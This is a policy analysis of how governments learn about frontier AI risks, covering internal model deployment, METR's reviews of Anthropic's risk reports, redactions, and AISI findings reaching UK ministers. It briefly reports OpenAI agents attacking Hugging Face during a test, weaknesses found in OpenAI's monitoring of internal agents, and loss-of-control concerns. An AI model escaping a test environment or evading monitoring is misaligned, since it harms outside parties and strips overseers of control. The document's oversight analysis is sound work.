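Even if a launch follows, the test comes too late for some risks, because by then the model may have spent months writing code for its successor with access to the company's own systems. Companies monitor such use, but not always well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the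 ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Leaving out internal models can also hide a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. The internal models contradict that reading, and adding them raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

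A government that wanted the full picture would need four kinds of fact, and the developer holds nearly all of them.

| What a government would need to know | Who knows it | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Which models a company uses internally, and since when | The developer | In the EU, notice that a model meets the compute threshold |
| How much of the research AI does | The developer, roughly | Occasional voluntary figures |
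| How much faster models are improving | The developer; METR in Anthropic's case | METR's published estimates |
| Incidents during training and testing | The developer; sometimes an outside victim | Reports, if the incident fits a legal definition |

Some of these facts are hard to establish even from inside the companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of criticisms by the advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. That could be a large or small share of the work, depending on the size of the tasks. If AI led 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people led 74 that each took ten hours, AI would lead 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work.

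Experiments no longer settle how much AI speeds up software developers. METR (2026) tried to measure this by having developers do some tasks without AI, but more and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. The results probably left out the developers who gained most from AI.

A company can also be unaware of its own failures. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A duty to report would not have revealed the gap sooner, though an outside inspector might have.

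### Which duties reach inside?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so each developer decides what to assess and how. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mention Model 2 or whether officials asked about it.

SB 53 also requires the developer's published safety framework to cover internal use, but a developer can meet that requirement without committing to much. Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility.

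The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring the right information. Signatories must explain in their model report how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also agree to run lighter tests at set points during development, for example when more staff get access. But the report is due around the time of release, so the AI Office may receive this information months after it would have been most useful, and may never receive it for a model like Model 2.

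The AI Act is unclear about models in internal use. Recital 97 says the duties on models should not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that helps build the next commercial model is essential to a product, while a company could reply that research is exempt.

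One of the plainest warnings went to investors. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Securities law covers only companies that want to sell shares, and only facts that matter to investors, but here it led to a disclosure that no AI law had required.

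### METR's October review

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different danger, that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

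Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

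A government that read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. It should also worry that the low rating depended on the models' limited capabilities, which protect people only until the models improve.

### How fast is the research speeding up?

METR next studied how quickly that was happening. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models' scores. They did not ask to try those models.

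METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reports. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish for its overall judgement of "around twice", and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

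METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why a figure like this could be compatible with only a doubling.

Suppose growth in training compute and better methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year, two in total. Doubling the total to four without faster growth in compute would require three units from better methods, three times as many as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace without more experiments takes nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra's full range at this step is four to nine times, which rises to roughly ten once she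 allows for the easiest ideas running out.

The weak point is the assumption about experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubled the effective labour and the company tripled its research compute, progress would speed up by a factor of about 2.4, with AI contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.64. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from research compute.

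This dispute is partly about definitions, because extra compute bought in response to AI is also an effect of AI. But if research compute explains much of the acceleration, a government could slow it by limiting that compute, which is easier to measure than AI's contribution to an idea. To do that, officials would need to know how a company divides its computing power. METR had planned a related check of the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped it midway.

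### What Anthropic kept out of the public version

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Governments may need to check this finding more than any other, but they cannot do so from the report.

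Anthropic's August report shows how much a public version can leave out. The public text said that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private text gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

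The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second paper published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

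Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. That is a good reason not to publish a training method, but confidentiality is a less persuasive reason to withhold the evidence from a government that can keep secrets. Byrne also argued this when Anthropic refused to give the Commons business committee the full report.

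### Who was told about the Hugging Face attack?

The attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is a good case for judging reporting duties, because it began during a company's test and harmed an outsider.

| Who needed to know | What the public record shows | Duty to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Benifei said the EU learned of it from a company blog post; the Commission demanded information in October | Five-day deadline in the Code of Practice, if it covers tests |
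| California's emergency office | No report is public | None, because the harm fell outside SB 53's definition |
| British ministers | MPs asked on 4 September what duties existed | None in AI law |
| METR | Carried out a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour | None; it needed OpenAI's cooperation |

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Parliament's questions in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether Narayan thought them adequate. She also asked what the government had discussed with developers about containing their models, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

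More than a month after the disclosure, a parliamentary technology committee still had to ask whether anyone had been required to tell the government.

A better reporting duty would cover any model that escapes a test environment or gains access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone dies. Limiting the duty to failures that reach outside the company or disable its monitoring would keep the number of reports manageable. Without that limit, companies could object that tests produce small failures every day and that reporting them all would take too much work. First reports would have to stay confidential, since they may describe unfixed weaknesses.

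### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The October reviewers had worked under the terms that applied before this arrangement.

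The comparison with bank supervisors overstates METR's independence, because supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organisations are socially too close for an audit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the November team discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

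METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The evaluators' lack of authority is the more serious problem, as the dropped compute check showed. The SAFE AI Act would solve this by making them government employees.

Staffing would then be the main difficulty. Placing six people at each of six developers would take 36 people, as many as the EU's whole evaluation unit had in July. Each of them would also be a target for spies. An easier first step would be to require companies to give a designated agency the unredacted version of any outside assessment. METR already works with AISI and provides technical help to the EU AI Office, so officials could ask METR about what they read.

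Not everyone thinks confidential access is enough. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see and dispute the evidence. Companies could safely publish some of it, such as the date most staff began using each model.

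### Can staff speak?

Employees know about internal use before any evaluator does. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

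The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company needs rules on what staff may share, since a careless disclosure could give valuable secrets to a rival or a thief. But if staff cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, they will probably say less, and the evaluator will learn less from being there.

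SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to approved evaluators, and bind those evaluators to the same confidentiality as the company's own staff.

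## Did the findings reach decision-makers in time to matter?

In 2026 AISI's findings often reached British ministers within days, but it is much harder to show that they changed a decision. Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the institute's letter of 29 November, quoted it to MPs the next day and announced a package of measures. Most of the binding measures were under way before the letter arrived. Ministers also responded quickly to AISI's cyber tests in April, but mainly with advice. Parliament had still not passed the main cybersecurity bill when an AI-enabled attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in late November.

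### What would count as evidence?

A finding mattered if it reached a decision-maker and changed a decision that came in time to make a difference.

It is easiest to prove that decision-makers received a finding, because a dated letter or a statement in Parliament is enough. But findings can also reach them without leaving a record. According to the UK government, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in December 2025, so she could have passed on results to Downing Street in conversation.

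It is harder to prove that a finding changed a decision. The best sign is that the decision includes a detail from the finding that the decision-maker could not easily have learned elsewhere. Dates can rule out a finding as the cause. For example, a minister might announce money for hospital cybersecurity on 10 June and cite a test published on 1 June, but the test was not the reason if the Treasury had agreed the sum in March.

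A citation in a speech shows that the speaker knew of the finding, but it is weak evidence that the finding influenced the decision. A politician who has already decided will look for an authority to quote.

Whether a decision came in time depends on what it was meant to achieve. A developer can fix a model most easily before launch, a government can protect hospitals until attackers have comparable tools, and Parliament can amend a bill until it passes.

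Classified briefings make it harder for outsiders to judge whether findings influenced decisions. A finding that seems to have been ignored may have prompted a secret decision, and outsiders may credit a published finding with a decision that officials had already made after a classified briefing.

Praise for AISI usually focuses on its work more than on what governments did with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective", but of the achievements they list, only the vulnerabilities it found could have changed what anyone did, and developers decided whether to fix those.

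### The letter of 29 November

According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the letter. They told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

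The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a further passage warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He said that the letter "came in yesterday" and read out two passages, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He then announced four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, sets out in full:

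- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification:** Outside experts, perhaps working inside the companies, check how developers manage risk.
- **AI for good:** Governments maximise the benefits of AI and keep powerful models away from bad actors.

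AISI's warning became more definite as others repeated it. Burnham told the committee that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the official transcript, this is his own comment on the passage he had just read, but Reuters attributed the words to AISI's letter. Anyone who read only the Reuters story would have thought AISI was more certain than the passages Burnham quoted suggest.

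### What was binding in the response?

The table lists the main measures from the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Measure | Practical force | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Four principles | None yet; Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 | Burnham's September promise to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda |
| Request that companies be transparent and work with AISI | Voluntary | Continues AISI's existing approach |
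| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | A permanent forum for ministers | New |
| Reviews of the DWP attack and of all departments' cyber defences | Instructions to officials | The attack |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Once law, requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines | In Parliament since 2025 |
| Amendment to the Bill | Commits the government to review whether the rules should cover its own services | Probably the attack |
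| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Public spending | The Budget, before the letter |

The Cabinet committee is the only new measure here with no obvious origin other than the letter. But by October Burnham already had an AI taskforce reporting directly to him.

The timing also suggests that the letter came at the end of the process. Burnham's office published its news release, which included a name for the international agreement, ten minutes before it published the letter. Officials are unlikely to have prepared all this in a day. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before AISI wrote. He told Byrne that conversations with the companies and other leaders, as well as AISI, had led him to intervene, and that some people in the companies had told him governments needed to.

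Burnham may therefore have heard the advice before the letter put it in writing. The letter would still be useful, because MPs could read the government's evidence on the day of the government's announcement.

Peers could still amend the Bill in the House of Lords, and according to Smith, the government intended its October clause on inspecting AI companies for this Bill. International agreement is slower. Burnham wants it during Britain's G20 presidency but accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

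The public got more immediate advice on 2 December, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

### How long had AISI held the evidence?

Some of what the letter said was already about a year old. For its December 2025 trends report, AISI had already tested models on simplified AI research tasks, because it saw a possible risk in AI that greatly speeds up AI development. AISI also reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, which supports the letter's doubts about safety techniques.

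Other evidence was more recent. On 5 November, 24 days before the letter, METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. AISI published its study of how easily overseers can catch a misbehaving model three days after the letter. But the study drew on AISI's pre-release tests, so AISI must have had much of that evidence when it wrote to Burnham.

AISI did not necessarily delay its warning, even though the parts of its argument were already old. The conclusion depends on comparing two speeds, and the best public measurement of how fast research was accelerating had only just appeared. However, AISI could have reached the same conclusion earlier from confidential information.

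In his answer to MPs on 9 September, reported by AJ Bell, Burnham said nothing as strong as he did in November. If AISI already held its November view by then and had not briefed him privately, the government lost about 11 weeks.

### From cyber tests to policy

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 had a clearer path to policy, because several public bodies responded within weeks:

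1. **7 April:** Anthropic announced the model.
2. **15 April:** Two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats.
3. **By 16 April:** AISI had published its first results.
4. **13 May:** AISI reported that a newer version had completed both of its simulated attacks.
5. **15 May:** The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement.
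6. **12 October:** The government extended a programme that uses frontier AI to find flaws in its own software.

In their letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. Kendall was the science secretary, and AISI was part of her department, so she could have known its results before the public did.

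techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) also describes a letter published at the same time in the Financial Times by Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyberattacks. Horne urged organisations to improve their basic security. techUK links the ministers' letter to announcements about the new models and to AISI's finding that models such as Mythos were substantially better at attacks than any it had tested before. Anthropic's announcement may have been enough to prompt the letters, but AISI independently confirmed that it was more than advertising.

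A month later the FCA and its partners warned that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and did so faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. The warning fits both AISI's results and Anthropic's claims, so it is unclear from the wording whose evidence the regulators used. The result dated 13 May in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* probably came too late to shape the statement, unless the regulators saw it in advance.

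The statement created no new requirements, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) calls it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules on governance and resilience. A bank that ignored it could find it harder to justify its security measures after an attack.

The software programme had the most measurable results. Narayan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that two pilots found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The total does not show how serious the flaws were. Narayan does not name the departments, so it is unclear whether the DWP took part, and does not say whether AISI's tests prompted the pilots.

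AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyberattacks by four to seven months. By that estimate, counting from 7 April, attackers could expect a freely available model comparable to Mythos Preview between early August and early November. The April letters therefore gave businesses several months to prepare. Narayan extended the government's own programme near the end of that period, and the DWP attack came just after it, on 27 November.

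The DWP attack does not prove that the government was unprepared. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that staff had followed a well-rehearsed plan and taken services offline as a precaution, that regular payments continued, and that nothing so far suggested personal data had been stolen. He inferred from the attack's speed and nature that AI tools had enabled it, and nobody has said publicly which model the attackers used. But nearly eight months after Mythos Preview appeared, the government had still not decided whether its own services should follow the Bill's rules.

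### The Five Eyes warning

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026 their leaders warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Axios describes the warning in one sentence and gives none of the evidence behind it.

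The Five Eyes leaders' warning was not as late as it sounds coming five weeks after the regulators' statement, because the regulators had described what models could already do, while the leaders predicted what would happen to the number or severity of attacks.

Later British figures appear to support the prediction. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no absolute numbers, and a rise from one report a month to seven would fit his description. After months of warnings, organisations may also have been more likely to notice and report the use of AI.

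The warning does not seem to have led to any particular public decision. President Trump ordered a classified cyber benchmark three weeks before it. Four days after it, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but the officials who made the request were already reviewing new models. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. If so, another warning was of little use, because officials already agreed that the threat was serious but not on what to do about it.

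The governments may have acted in secret. Intelligence agencies can share details of an attack or alert a power company without announcing it, so the public record is probably least complete in this case.

### A report without a decision, and a decision without a report

AISI's trends report of December 2025 is the clearest example of a finding that seems to have led to no public decision. The UK government promised to use the report to inform policy decisions. Some of the report's evidence was strong, notably the randomised trial on recovering a virus. But in September 2026 Narayan still offered MPs no commitment to legislate.

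The report's design made it easy not to respond to. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* notes that AISI did not intend the report to recommend policies. The report also named no companies. These were reasonable choices for a scientific body that depends on developers' cooperation, but they left others to work out what the government should do. The report may still have influenced ministers in ways that left no trace, such as making them more willing to fund AISI.

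In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models without publishing a finding about the danger. This shows that governments can act fast without publishing anything first. But without a published finding, outsiders cannot judge whether the action was justified.

### The dates compared

| Case | When the evidence arose | When the body knew | When it reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
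| AISI's trends report | November 2023 to October 2025 | As it tested each model | December 2025 | No decision traced |
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | By early April 2026 | By 16 April, possibly before the launch | April and 13 May 2026 | Letters to business in April; regulators' statement on 15 May |
| US action against Anthropic's models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No published finding | Withdrawal ordered on 12 June 2026 |
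| Five Eyes warning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 22 June 2026 | No decision traced |
| AISI's letter to Burnham | Partly by December 2025, partly in autumn 2026 | By 29 November 2026 | To Burnham on 29 November; to the public on 30 November | Principles and a Cabinet committee on 30 November |

Ministers visibly responded to AISI in two cases, both times within about a week. The longer and less certain delays came before the institute reported and between the first response and any binding rule.

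### Access, crisis or good evidence?

Direct access to leaders probably helps a finding arrive quickly without guaranteeing that anyone acts on it. Access is one explanation for AISI's influence, since AISI is part of the government and its directors can write to the prime minister. But AISI already had a senior member of staff advising the prime minister in December 2025, when its trends report led to no visible decision. Intelligence agencies have at least as much access, and the Five Eyes warning led to no publicly visible decision either.

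The dates are more consistent with a response to crises. Ministers wrote to businesses eight days after Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Burnham spoke to MPs three days after the DWP attack. The trends report, by contrast, came out in a month without a comparable shock.

This explanation has problems too. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face was surely a shock, but Narayan did not announce until 12 October that officials were developing plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. He also said the government was considering how organisations could report near misses. Before the DWP attack, Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the attack may have affected the timing and tone of his announcement more than its content.

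A crisis can also draw attention to the wrong risk. The DWP attack involved people using AI tools, while AISI's letter was mainly about AI companies losing control of increasingly capable systems. The measures in Burnham's package that had practical force mostly dealt with cybersecurity. Better government cybersecurity would help with attacks like the one on the DWP but do much less about loss of control.

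The quality of the evidence explains the differences least well. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar scores on many cyber tests, but Mythos Preview got far more attention, probably because it came first and because Anthropic announced it alongside an initiative to secure critical software, which Epoch AI puts at more than $100 million. A randomised trial in the trends report also led to less visible action than a letter whose authors twice stressed their uncertainty.

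Good evidence may still affect what happens after a leader starts paying attention. Without AISI's tests, ministers in April would have had to rely mainly on a company's claims about its own product. A government that acts on a false alarm also risks being ignored the next time.

What the companies told Burnham may better explain what happened in November. He said that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed, and he spoke to two of their leaders before AISI's letter arrived. If those conversations persuaded him, the companies had more influence than AISI, which monitors them. That would be worrying, because companies can choose when to raise the alarm. AISI's letter at least meant that Burnham did not have to rely on the companies alone.

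Five cases are too few to show whether findings usually reach decision-makers in time to matter. They also overrepresent public decisions, since a success outside public view, such as a developer fixing a flaw before launch, would seldom appear in the record.

### What parliamentary committees concluded

Two committees judged parts of this system in November 2026, both before Burnham received the letter. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee looked at how well Britain prepares for emergencies in general. Its report *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November, found that the government "appears complacent" and that most resilience plans do not allow for several emergencies at once. Britain has dozens of committees, strategies and action plans for resilience, but most of them are not connected to each other.

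This criticism also applies to AI monitoring. AISI can test a model and the NCSC can warn about attacks, but someone has to turn those findings into instructions for a hospital or a government department. The peers recommended giving one Cabinet minister sole responsibility for resilience. Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could do part of this job, but a committee spreads responsibility among several ministers.

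The peers also thought the law was taking too long. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in development for more than five years and that the committee wanted it to cover more organisations. Two weeks later, after the attack on the DWP, the government promised to review whether to include its own services. The committee's warning came 11 days before the attack, which left enough time for a department to check its defences but not to change the law.

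The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 October, then current representatives of four companies, and then AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report five weeks later, on 18 November.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and put much of the blame on the framework around it. Several of the ten gaps the committee identified help explain why findings so often lead only to advice. Britain has not defined which AI risks are unacceptable, so ministers have to decide how seriously to take each result. The government also has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. If AISI found a serious danger a week before a launch and the developer disagreed,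 the government could do little except try to persuade the company.

Burnham's principles address some of the same gaps, including incident reporting and independent verification. Byrne, who chairs the committee, said the principles echoed its report. Byrne has an interest in claiming influence, but the committee published its recommendations 12 days before Burnham spoke, so the claim is plausible. The principles would close the gaps only if Parliament or an international agreement made them binding. The committee argued that no single measure would be enough. It wants the government to explain how new laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention would work together.

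The Lords committee recommended that the prime minister make an annual statement to Parliament on resilience. A year between statements would be too long for AI. The government could instead publish a short reply to each major AISI finding within two months, as it normally does for select committee reports. The reply would state which department received the finding, what that department decided and when.
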